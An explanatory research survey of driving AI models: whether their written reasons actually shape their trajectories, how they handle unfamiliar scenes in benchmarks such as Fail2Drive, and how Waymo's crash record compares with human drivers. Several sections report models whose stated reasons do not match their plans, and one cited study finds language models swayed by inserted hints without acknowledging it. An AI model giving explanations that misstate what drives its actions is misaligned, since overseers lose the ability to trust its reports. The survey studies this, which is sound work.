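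Bends in the road could distort this measure. A car that travels a distance *d* along a bend of radius *R* moves sideways from its original heading by roughly *d*²/2*R*, even if it stays in the centre of its lane. Alpamayo plans 6.4 seconds ahead. At 15 metres per second (34 mph), the car covers 96 metres in that time, and a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres takes it about 4.6 metres to one side. If that bend goes right and the model writes "nudge left" and gives a truck an extra metre, its trajectory still ends 3.6 metres to the right, and the test counts a contradiction. A car that nudges left and then returns to the middle of its lane can also fail the test.

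The problem probably affects Alpamayo more than AutoVLA. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's typical "left" and "right" trajectories ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests many were turns at junctions. The Alpamayo examples in the study are small nudges round trucks and barricades. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a paper on monitoring these models as they drive, identifies the general difficulty that a model often describes its manoeuvre relative to the scene but outputs its trajectory as a list of raw positions.

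Bends in the road can't easily explain the whole result. Left and right bends should roughly cancel out over many scenes, so real nudges would still leave a gap between the typical "left" and "right" trajectories. For Alpamayo-1.5, the gap was 0.01 metres. But bends can shift an endpoint by several metres, so with only 155 scenes, a real difference of half a metre could disappear by chance.

Measuring the sideways distance from the centre of the lane would remove most of the problem. Researchers could also use "mistake" edits, such as changing "left" to "right" in the text for a single scene. The road stays the same, so they could check whether the trajectory moves towards the side named in the new text.

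Another experiment changed the images instead of the model's text. Manalu and colleagues erased an object that the model had given as a reason, such as a stopped truck, and had the model write its reasoning and plan again. They prepared 157 such objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The new reasoning consistently left out the missing object, which is good evidence that the words depend on the images.

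The planned path did not always change when the stated reason did. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but it planned almost the same path. The study gives examples of these mismatches but does not report how often they occurred.

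### Does a model know which objects matter?

A car could follow its stated reasons faithfully and still have bad reasons. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, a benchmark from September 2026, tested whether models can tell which objects affect the car's behaviour. They sorted the objects in each scene into three groups:

- An **active** object affects the car now. If it had been absent for the past two seconds, the car's present speed, acceleration or change of heading would be different. A green light that lets the car proceed is active.
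- A **dormant** object does not affect the car now but could do so within half a second, through a single physically possible change. A pedestrian waiting beside a crossing is dormant.
- A **distractor** is visible but neither active nor dormant, such as a car parked on the shoulder.

By these definitions, the stalled van is active. An officer standing beside it with lowered arms is dormant if the car has no reason to respond yet, but becomes active when they raise an arm to stop traffic.

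The benchmark contains 7,285 questions about recorded scenes in Boston and Singapore. Some ask what is allowing the car to proceed. Others ask what would change if the light turned red, or whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. An AI model drafted the causal labels, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the drafts. In a later check of 365 questions, an independent annotator disagreed with three answers.

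Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general-purpose models that handle images and language. The general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2 scored highest, at 70.6%, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Four driving models did worse than chance, including Alpamayo-1.5 at 36.9%. Such low scores reflect more than causal understanding, because the researchers marked unreadable answers as wrong and some models had a strong tendency to answer "no".

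Training for driving seems to have made some models answer worse. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 points below Cosmos-Reason-2, which Chembu and colleagues treat as its parent model. OpenREAD, another driving model, scored only 2.3 points below its parent. The researchers suspect that rewarding Alpamayo for reasoning that agreed with its trajectory led it to favour explanations that fit ordinary driving. They did not retrain any model to test this, and they compared rewards across only three models.

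Across the 13 models, scores on the questions had almost no correlation with trajectory accuracy (*r* = −0.1). UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate trajectories but came seventh on the questions. This evidence is limited because, with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also can't show whether any one of them uses its answers when it drives.

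Another 1,000 tests address that question more directly. In each, the model had to imagine a change, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crossing, answer a question about it and plan a trajectory for it. ORION's trajectory stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory changed meaningfully in the right direction in 16.8%, and even the best model, WiseAD, did so in fewer than half.

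### Two results for the same model

Chembu and colleagues also replaced the written reasoning of four models, much as the KAIST researchers did. In a scene where a car is accelerating straight through a green light, they inserted five reasons, which called for caution near a pedestrian, emergency braking for a red light, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. None of them measurably changed Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory, and the researchers described its reasoning as "functionally decorative". The KAIST study, however, found that changing the meaning of the reasoning did change the same model's trajectory.

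| | KAIST study | CausalDriveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 349 | One |
| Recordings | In the format Alpamayo was built for | From nuScenes, a different dataset |
| New text | Edited versions of the model's own sentence | Five reasons written for the test |
| Measurement | Distance between trajectories, minus the effect of a paraphrase | Comparison of plotted trajectories |

Part of the conflict may come from the measurements. In the KAIST study, changing the meaning of the text moved Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory an average of 0.5 to 0.6 metres more than paraphrasing it did. That shift would be hard to see on a plot of a path tens of metres long. The average may also hide large effects in some scenes and none in others, since there is little for the text to change when the road is clear and the light is green.

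Alpamayo-1.5 still ignored the inserted reasons after Chembu and colleagues hid both the images and the car's past motion. This is harder to explain, because the words should have mattered more once the model had so little else to use. Perhaps the input was too unlike its training data, or the new text never reached the part of the model that plans. The method did work for OpenREAD, whose trajectories spread out when the researchers hid the images, but Alpamayo has a different design. Elsewhere in the benchmark, the researchers prompted Alpamayo-1.5 to write its trajectory as a list of numbers, although a separate planning module normally produces the trajectory. If they used similar prompts here, they may have bypassed that module.

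The KAIST result deserves more weight because it covers many more scenes, uses the model's normal input and controls for wording. It shows that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning can influence its trajectory. Chembu and colleagues saw no influence in one scene, but that cannot disprove the KAIST result, and they limit their conclusion to that scene. Both studies found that deleting the reasoning makes almost no difference while the images are available. *Commit2Drive* (2026) takes a similar view of the wider evidence, describing the reasoning in such models as often ungrounded or only weakly connected to the trajectory.

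### Training models to match their reasons

Developers can reward a model for acting in line with its words. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) reports that two models trained only on examples scored 67% and 62% for consistency between reasoning and action, and that reinforcement learning improved consistency. The KAIST results partly fit this pattern. Alpamayo-1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, responded more consistently to changes of meaning than Alpamayo-R1 did, but it was no better at ending up on the side it had named.

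A model's driving can improve without its stated reasons improving. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues' *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (July 2026) compared the driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 examples. The trajectories often improved even when a human judge found the reasoning unchanged or worse.

Foutter and colleagues then trained a driving model to produce consistent reasons. It writes a description of the scene, a justification and a short decision such as "yield", and then plans a trajectory. A separate AI model called Pinocchio checks five links in this chain:

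- whether the description fits the images
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the decision follows from the justification
- whether the trajectory carries out the decision
- whether the trajectory also fits the justification

During training, the driving model receives a reward that, leaving out a small term for correct formatting, is:

Reward = −(trajectory error) + Σ log *c*ᵢ, summed from i = 1 to 5

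Here *c*ᵢ is Pinocchio's estimate of the probability that link *i* is consistent, and log is the natural logarithm. The model loses about 0.1 points for a link rated 0.9 and about 2.3 for a link rated 0.1, so a single obvious contradiction can outweigh a noticeable improvement in the trajectory.

The table compares versions of the model on about 20,000 recorded scenes in Germany. All the versions were trained on scenes in the United States.

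| Training | Fully consistent outputs | Average trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Plus a reward for accurate trajectories | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Plus a reward for reasoning like an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Plus Pinocchio's reward | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Compared with the reward for trajectories alone, Pinocchio's reward raised consistency by 18 percentage points but also raised the average error by about 4%. Consistency was 4 points higher than with the reward for expert-like reasoning. On American scenes that the model had not trained on, consistency was 17 points higher and the error 3% higher than with the trajectory-only reward. The trade-off is worthwhile if the explanations matter, although nearly two-fifths of the outputs for German scenes still contained an inconsistency.

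Some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases, because Google's Gemini both supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio on what counts as consistent and judged the final results. Its judgements are still useful. When the researchers checked Gemini against four people on a sample of the reasoning, it agreed with the majority on about 87% to 95% of each kind of link.

A consistent explanation also isn't necessarily a faithful one. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write a perfectly consistent explanation but compute its trajectory without using the words. Only an intervention like KAIST's could rule this out.

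The researchers also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 recorded scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. The 1.6-fold improvement they report is therefore based on a difference of about two scenes.

### A planner that acts on named concepts

Another approach is to make the planner depend on the explanation. Engineers at Motional, which develops driverless taxis, and researchers at MIT built CW-Net, which converts a planner's internal representation of the scene into concepts such as "close to cyclist". According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they inserted it in the middle of an existing learned planner. The last part of the planner has to use these concepts to choose a trajectory, and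 the car explains itself by displaying the same concepts.

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test of CW-Net on a real car with a safety driver. The car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there.

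In another test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist. The driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but CW-Net showed that it was not. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system had braked. This made the driver more cautious around cyclists. In a larger online study using situations recorded in Las Vegas, CW-Net's explanations also helped people predict what the car would do.

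Tomov, who works at Motional, reports that CW-Net changed driving performance by less than 1%. Its explanations are more likely than free text to reflect the real reasons for the car's decisions, because the planner has to use them. They can still be wrong about the road, as in the cone example, where the error helped the engineers find the fault.

CW-Net's explanations affect its driving, but they are limited to a fixed set of concepts. If nobody has included a concept for an officer's signal, the planner can neither give the signal as its reason nor respond to it properly. Alpamayo can describe almost anything in the scene, but its trajectory may not depend on that description.

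### People also explain choices after the fact

People's explanations can be unfaithful too. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs and asked people why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. They often gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

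The comparison with driving models is loose because the people in the experiment explained a choice they had already made, while Alpamayo writes its reason before it plans. Its words could therefore affect the plan. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether reasoning written before an answer affects it, by inserting hints into the reasoning of three language models outside driving. The hints influenced the answers, but the models did not acknowledge this.

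A person might explain a manoeuvre just as unreliably as a car does, so a car's unfaithful explanation isn't evidence that it decides less well than a person. But testers can rerun the same moment on the road, change one word of the car's reasoning and see whether it still pulls out, which they can't do with a human driver.

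## How well do learned models drive in situations missing from their training?

A car may respond well to something new even if its written explanations are unreliable. Researchers therefore have to test learned models by watching how they drive in situations their training did not cover.

### Why a familiar test can reward memory

Suppose a model trains on hundreds of simulated roadworks, each with a warning sign, a row of cones and a blocked lane. It could learn to avoid blocked lanes, or just to change lanes when it sees the sign. The driving looks the same as long as every test includes the sign. To tell the two apart, a tester has to remove the sign and leave the lane blocked.

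CARLA, a free simulator widely used in driving research, has a limited set of objects and scenarios, and researchers often test models on the same scenarios they used for training. Many published results are therefore weak evidence of how well models drive in new situations. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) adds 17 new classes of scenario to CARLA and bars developers from training on them.

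Fail2Drive pairs every new route with a familiar one, because a low score on a new scenario could also come from an awkward road or heavy traffic. Its 200 simulated routes average 219 metres and form 100 pairs. The two routes in a pair have the same road layout and traffic, and differ only in the feature under test. In one pair, a pedestrian crosses the familiar route and an animal crosses the new one. If a model stops for the pedestrian but hits the animal, the road and traffic can't be the cause.

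The benchmark measures the effect of each change with a formula that *BLUE* (2026) also sets out:

Relative change = 100 × (*M*ₙₑw − *M*fₐₘᵢₗᵢₐᵣ) / *M*fₐₘᵢₗᵢₐᵣ

Here *M* is a score, such as the percentage of routes that the car completes successfully.

### Seven models on changed roads

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models three times each. The average success rate fell from about 63% on familiar routes to 48% on new ones, a drop of 15 percentage points. The paper's 22.8% figure is the relative fall, averaged over the seven models. Orion's success rate fell least, from 52% to 46%, and PlanT 2.0's fell most, from 85% to 58%. PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop even though it receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator instead of having to detect them.

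A rule-based planner with the same privileged information succeeded on 97.0% of familiar routes and 95.3% of new ones, which confirms that a car can drive nearly all the routes. The researchers had extended this planner to handle the new scenarios, so its results don't show that rules cope better with novelty.

The next table shows how much scores fell with each kind of change. It covers HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0, the four models that drove familiar routes reliably. The score combines the success rate with a driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions.

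| What is new | Example | Average relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour that the car needs | Waiting at a completely blocked road | 53.6% |
| Something to steer around | An unfamiliar obstacle in the lane | 33.6% |
| Something to slow down for | An animal crossing instead of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| Something irrelevant | Roadworks on the other side of the road | 4.4% |

The models had evidently learned, in a fairly general way, to slow down for things ahead. They were much worse at steering around unfamiliar obstacles, which a car must do when a van is lying on its side in the lane.

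The largest fall is harder to interpret because it reflects difficulty as well as novelty. The road is completely blocked on the new route, while on the familiar route paired with it, the model only has to follow a clear road. The roadworks pairs are a cleaner test of novelty because the lane is blocked in both routes.

### Missing signs, blocked roads and a painted wall

The roadworks results closely match the hypothetical case of the missing sign. When the researchers removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s combined score fell from 33 to 0. PlanT 2.0 relied on the cones instead, and its score fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the cones, even though the large sign was still there.

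Trucks, vans or hay bales completely blocked some of the roads. The car should have stopped and waited 60 seconds for the simulator to remove the obstacle. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed, and crashed. Better perception would not have prevented this. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that models tended to keep following the lane in unfamiliar situations, where they needed a fallback such as stopping.

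In one extreme scenario, a wall blocked the road, usually with a large photograph of a road printed on it. Every model's score fell from around 100 to 0. SimLingo planned a path along the road in the photograph. TransFuser++ also failed, although its lidar can detect a solid wall whatever is printed on it. Few drivers will meet such a wall, and the scenario had only five versions, but the result suggests that TransFuser++ had not learned to stop for every solid object in its path.

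Some drops in score overstate how much the driving worsened. When the researchers partly covered stop signs with textures such as snow or stickers, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. SimLingo still recognised the signs, but it stopped farther from the line, which CARLA penalised. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) argues more broadly that a driving score mixes up whether a car attempts a manoeuvre and whether it completes it without hitting anything. The paper proposes varying one measured quantity at a time, such as the gap in oncoming traffic. With the stalled van, a tester could then separately measure how large a gap the car waits for and how often it collides when it goes.

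### Newer models, and what happens when engineers study the test

Models have improved since then. *AutoAgent0* (October 2026) gives success rates for several newer ones. It also tests a system of the same name that checks a model's plans during driving and looks for alternatives.

| System | Familiar routes | New routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 18% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24% |
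| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21% |
| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 95.3% | 85.3% | 10% |

BridgeDrive succeeds on 75% of the new routes, compared with 61% for the best of the original seven models. But its success rate drops from familiar to new routes by about the same proportion as the average for those seven. The newer models drive better in general, but they still succeed roughly a fifth less often on new routes.

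AutoAgent0 halves that fall. When its rules reject the model's plan, a general-purpose AI model chooses another manoeuvre, such as braking, going round or reversing, which the rules also check. In tests with a weaker driving model, SparseDriveV2, checking alone cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the success rate fell from 63% to 60%, because a car that rejects its only plan can do little except stop. With better detection and a choice of manoeuvres, the success rate rose to 83%, although collisions rose to 0.145 per route. Choosing a manoeuvre takes seconds, which is too slow for an emergency.

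Training can also teach a model the missing fallback. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a model that learned partly from dangerous moments in its own driving, just before an expert had to take over. The model slowed and stopped at completely blocked roads, which were absent from its training, while SimLingo often kept its speed and hit the obstacle. Its success rate on the new routes was about 8 points higher than SimLingo's. The paper suggests that the model learned a general habit of slowing when something blocks its path. If that hypothesis is correct, the behavior would count as novel in the sense used in this report.

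The highest scores on Fail2Drive come from *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which combined existing driving models with a library of hand-built skills, such as passing an obstacle and returning to the lane. AI coding agents studied records of test drives and revised the skills, while the driving models stayed the same. The best combination succeeded on 96.5% of routes, but this figure averages familiar and new routes and reflects the added skills as well as the driving models.

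That version had been revised based on Fail2Drive runs. Huang and colleagues also tested the version from before those revisions. With a driving model called AutoMoT, the average success rate was 64% for the model alone, 82% with the earlier version and 89% with the revised one. With SimLingo, the figures were 67%, 80% and 92%. The earlier version's results are better evidence of how the system handles unfamiliar situations, because the later gains show how quickly engineers, or their coding agents, can fix a problem they have already seen.

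### Rare scenes from German roads

Simulated hay bales and printed walls may differ from what cars encounter on real roads. For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) built the KITScenes LongTail dataset from real recordings. Over two years, they drove in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest, choosing routes with many construction zones and junctions. They selected a thousand nine-second scenes, including accidents, road closures, heavy rain, snow and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. The test uses 400 of them.

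"Rare" here partly means rare in nuScenes, an older and widely used dataset. About 88% of nuScenes was recorded in daylight, so night driving counts as rare. A model with broader training data may have been trained on plenty of night driving, so a good score on these scenes isn't always evidence that it can handle something new.

Each model plans the next five seconds, and the researchers compare its plan with three reference trajectories for the scene. Each reference has a value:

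- 10 for driving as the human expert did
- 7 for the same manoeuvre at the wrong speed
- 4 for a reasonable manoeuvre that does not follow the navigation instruction
- 1 for leaving the road without a crash
- 0 for a crash

The "multi-manoeuvre score" is usually the value of the closest reference multiplied by the plan's similarity to it, which ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose the expert passed a stalled van and a model plans the same manoeuvre but too slowly. If the slow reference is worth 7 points and the plan's similarity to it is 0.75, the plan scores 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. Jerky or winding plans lose up to two points. A plan that resembles none of the references normally scores 3.5, and one that is inconsistent with the car's current motion scores 0.

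| Model | Reasons before acting? | Score | Score without its reasoning | Score when a simple controller carries out its stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | No | 2.74 | – | – |
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | – | – |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | – | – |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 3.85 | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 5.10 | 4.69 |

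These scores are low. Five of the seven models, including both Alpamayos, had a median of exactly 3.5, so their typical plan matched none of the references. Such a plan isn't necessarily dangerous, because three references can't cover every sensible response.

### Do reasoning models generalise better?

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. The four reasoning models scored 4.2 on average, compared with 3.2 for the other three models. The claim is true of three of the reasoning models, but the fourth, AutoVLA, scored below two of the other models, UniAD and DMAD, and its plans were farther from the expert's than those of any other model in the table.

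The models also differ in size, age and training data, any of which could explain the gap. The column without reasoning allows a fairer test, because it compares each model with itself. Removing the reasoning changed the scores very little, and three of the four models did slightly better without it. Alpamayo's advantage on these scenes therefore does not seem to come from the reasoning it produces during the test. Training a model to reason might still improve how it drives afterwards. Researchers could test this by training a model with and without written reasons, as *More Than Meets the Eye?* did, and comparing the results on these scenes.

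Broad knowledge may help more. Wagner and colleagues also prompted general-purpose models to plan a trajectory from a single front-camera image. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a general robotics model, scored 4.40, higher than AutoVLA and OneVL. Another robotics model, Molmo2-ER, scored only 2.15, so broad training does not guarantee a high score either.

The models' trajectories often failed to match their stated actions. Depending on the model, the trajectory carried out every stated action in 3% to 50% of scenes, with Alpamayo 2 at 14%. This adds to the evidence from the experiments in which researchers edited the models' reasons. Bends in the road may explain some of the mismatches, because this measure also compares steering with the car's original heading.

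The researchers then had a simple controller carry out the stated actions in place of the model's own trajectory. This improved the scores of eight of the ten reasoning models they tested, including AutoVLA, whose new score of 3.90 would have put it ahead of UniAD. AutoVLA apparently often worked out a reasonable response but failed to turn it into a good path. The two Alpamayo models scored worse with the controller, so their own trajectories were usually better than their stated actions.

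### What human raters make of Waymo's rare scenes

Waymo's dataset of rare situations is larger, and people judge the driving plans. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 segments from the company's driving logs. In one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, an automatic search selected 0.1% of the distance, and human reviewers kept about a third of that. The selection criteria cover situations similar to the examples of the van and the officer, including uniformed people directing traffic at construction sites, emergency vehicles blocking the road and overtaking on narrow single-lane roads.

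For each scene, trained raters choose three possible trajectories and score them from 0 to 10. They take off two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. A model's plan receives the full rating of a trajectory if it stays close enough to it. Beyond that limit, the score falls quickly:

Score = *r* × 0.1ᵏ⁻¹

Here *r* is the rating and *k* is the plan's distance from the rated trajectory, divided by the permitted distance. At higher speeds, the permitted sideways distance after three seconds is 1 metre, so a plan 1.2 metres to the side of a trajectory rated 10 scores 10 × 0.1⁰·² ≈ 6.3. The model receives its best score against any of the three rated trajectories, averaged over two moments in the plan. No plan scores below 4, even if it turns right where every rated trajectory turns left.

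This floor narrows the range of scores. In the first competition, in 2025, the leading model with a published description, Poutine, scored 7.986. *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.079 in May 2026, and the best published result in October was 8.135, from Seo and Joa's *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). The best score has risen by only 0.15 points. Some scenes are also much harder for models than others. A smaller version of DriveMA scored 8.060 overall but 7.251 on a set of especially challenging scenes.

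Seo and Joa used Alpamayo 1.5 without retraining it, although NVIDIA had built it for different cameras and a different vehicle. They converted Waymo's images to suit the model and added a small controller, trained on 120 Waymo scenes, that adjusts how strongly the written reasoning affects the trajectory at each step. This is good evidence that a model's driving can transfer to unfamiliar equipment and recordings.

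WOD-E2E mostly measures how models handle rare situations. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones, which Fail2Drive was built to test. Waymo released 2,037 of the WOD-E2E segments for training, and they cover the same kinds of scene as the test, so many competing models had trained on similar cases.

The Waymo results are another reason to doubt that reasoning models have a general advantage. AutoVLA, a reasoning model, scored 7.556, below the 7.779 scored by UniPlan, which writes no reasons. Xu and colleagues attribute the large differences among reasoning models to differences in training data, the style of the written reasons and the rewards used in training.

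### Have people and models faced the same scenes?

No study from 2026 appears to have tested people and models on the same unusual scenes. WOD-E2E records people's opinions of trajectories rather than their driving. A rater can replay the scene and check what the other road users did next, while a driver has to decide without knowing.

The closest comparison with human drivers uses ordinary driving. *DriveZero* reports the first end-to-end model to outscore the recorded human drivers on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on real scenes, where the humans scored 94.8 out of 100. Much of the model's advantage came from faster progress, for which it scored 92.5 and the humans 87.5. The recorded drivers were not trying to maximise a score and may have had good reasons to go more slowly. According to *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026), this version of NAVSIM is largely saturated and only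 tests plans that start from a normal position on the road, so it can't show whether a car would recover from a mistake.

Researchers could fill this gap by having people drive the Fail2Drive routes with a steering wheel and a screen. People would presumably stop for a pile of hay bales. It is less certain that they would stop for the printed wall, because a photograph of a road is hard to tell from a real road on a flat screen. If people hit it too, the models' failure there would be weak evidence of how they compare with human drivers.

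### What these tests leave open about commercial cars

The companies that run driverless taxis do not publish their models, so outsiders can't test them on Fail2Drive or KITScenes LongTail. Waymo's entry on WOD-E2E is a different system from the one in its taxis. Xu and colleagues built it from a general Gemini model, using only the public training segments and no earlier camera frames. Its score is a baseline for competitors and does not measure how Waymo's cars would handle the same scenes.

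A commercial car also has parts that most of the tested models lack, such as detailed maps, extra sensors, independent safety checks and staff who can help remotely. These could prevent many of the failures in Fail2Drive. For example, a car that checks lidar separately from its planner should stop for a printed wall. Avoiding these failures wouldn't show that commercial models have learned better concepts of obstacles and free space, because the models may use the same shortcuts while the other parts correct their errors.

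Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that the CARLA simulator is only partly realistic, and they regard robustness in it as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world. Even "necessary" may be too strong, since a model trained on real images could fail in CARLA because the simulator's graphics differ from those images.

Tests on recorded scenes avoid artificial graphics, but KITScenes LongTail and WOD-E2E are both open-loop, and each plan covers just five seconds. They can't measure whether a car would wait a full minute at a blocked road, or notice that an officer has stopped beckoning and raised an arm. Wagner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between their score and closed-loop results for one model, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation in those results.

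Road records show how the whole system performs in real traffic, including its failures. But when a commercial car handles a strange scene well, outsiders don't know whether its training included many similar scenes.

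## How do driverless cars on public roads compare with human drivers?

Waymo's driverless taxis have driven enough city miles for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers, and the taxis did much better. But Waymo also issued at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 because its cars misjudged situations that most drivers understand, such as a stopped school bus or a closed lane.

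### Waymo's injury record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same cities.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
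| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The first row amounts to about 183 injury crashes for driverless cars. Human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance. The count includes all injury crashes, regardless of who was at fault, including those that injured people outside the car.

The improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404, and injured pedestrians in 7 crashes instead of an expected 93. The improvement was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and a car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

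### Building the human benchmark

Dividing crashes by miles does not make a comparison fair unless the places, roads and driving conditions also match, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out. Waymo builds its benchmark as follows:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and yearly mileage from the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
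2. It counts the vehicles in crashes, not the crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. Counting crashes would make people look twice as safe as they were.
3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because busy districts have higher crash rates.
4. It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because about 32% of them never reach the police.

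Without the correction in the last step, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would be 74% lower instead of 82%. The airbag benchmark has no such correction and still shows an 82% reduction, so the correction can't explain most of the gap between Waymo and human drivers.

The benchmark does not account for the time of day, because mileage data for human drivers are not available by the hour. It also includes people in older cars with fewer safety features, but this explains little of the difference. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that the taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

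The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate for a driver like ReD or NIEON.

### Chance and deaths

Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals by treating crashes as independent random events. If the human benchmark is exact, Waymo's 183 injury crashes represent a reduction that could plausibly be between about 79% and 85%. The range for serious-injury crashes is wider, roughly 85% to 99%, because Waymo had only about three against an expected 58. These ranges account only for chance, not for errors in the benchmark, which could arise, for example, if a national estimate of unreported crashes is inaccurate for San Francisco.

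Intervals for individual crash types are wider still. In an earlier study of 56.7 million miles, the reduction in injury crashes at junctions was 96%, with an interval of 87% to 99%, according to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*.

Much less is known about deaths. Waymo includes them in its serious-injury figure but does not publish a separate rate, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes freeways, human drivers would have about three deaths in the distance Waymo has covered. Even a record of no deaths could be luck, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of having none over that distance.

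Waymo has simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are weaker evidence than road records because Waymo ran them itself and because they start from crashes that people caused, so they can't reveal kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car would have.

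### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, compared Waymo with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. Companies have had to tell the government about even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash.

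They put only 22% of 736 crashes in that category. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for these crashes and 81% lower for injury crashes. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own estimate.

The study may be slightly unfair to Waymo because it compared Waymo's reportable crashes with the crashes that human drivers actually reported. Many drivers don't report crashes because they want to protect their insurance premiums.

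The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco 35% below the human rate, whereas Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different years, and the IIHS figure includes crashes in which nobody was hurt. Waymo's benchmark for the city is also unusually high, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, partly because of the adjustments for location and unreported crashes. Readers who want a single figure for San Francisco should probably be cautious about both.

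IIHS president David Harkey accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but IIHS is more critical of the data. Researchers had to read the crash reports by hand, which won't be practical as fleets grow. The cars did not use freeways during the study, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Driverless taxis also often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure.

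Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated how much empty cars contribute to the gap in injuries between driverless and human crashes. In the crashes that Jang compared for severity, someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. This figure covers crash severity, not frequency, so it does not mean that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage disappears. Waymo's cars also have far fewer crashes that set off an airbag than human drivers do, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

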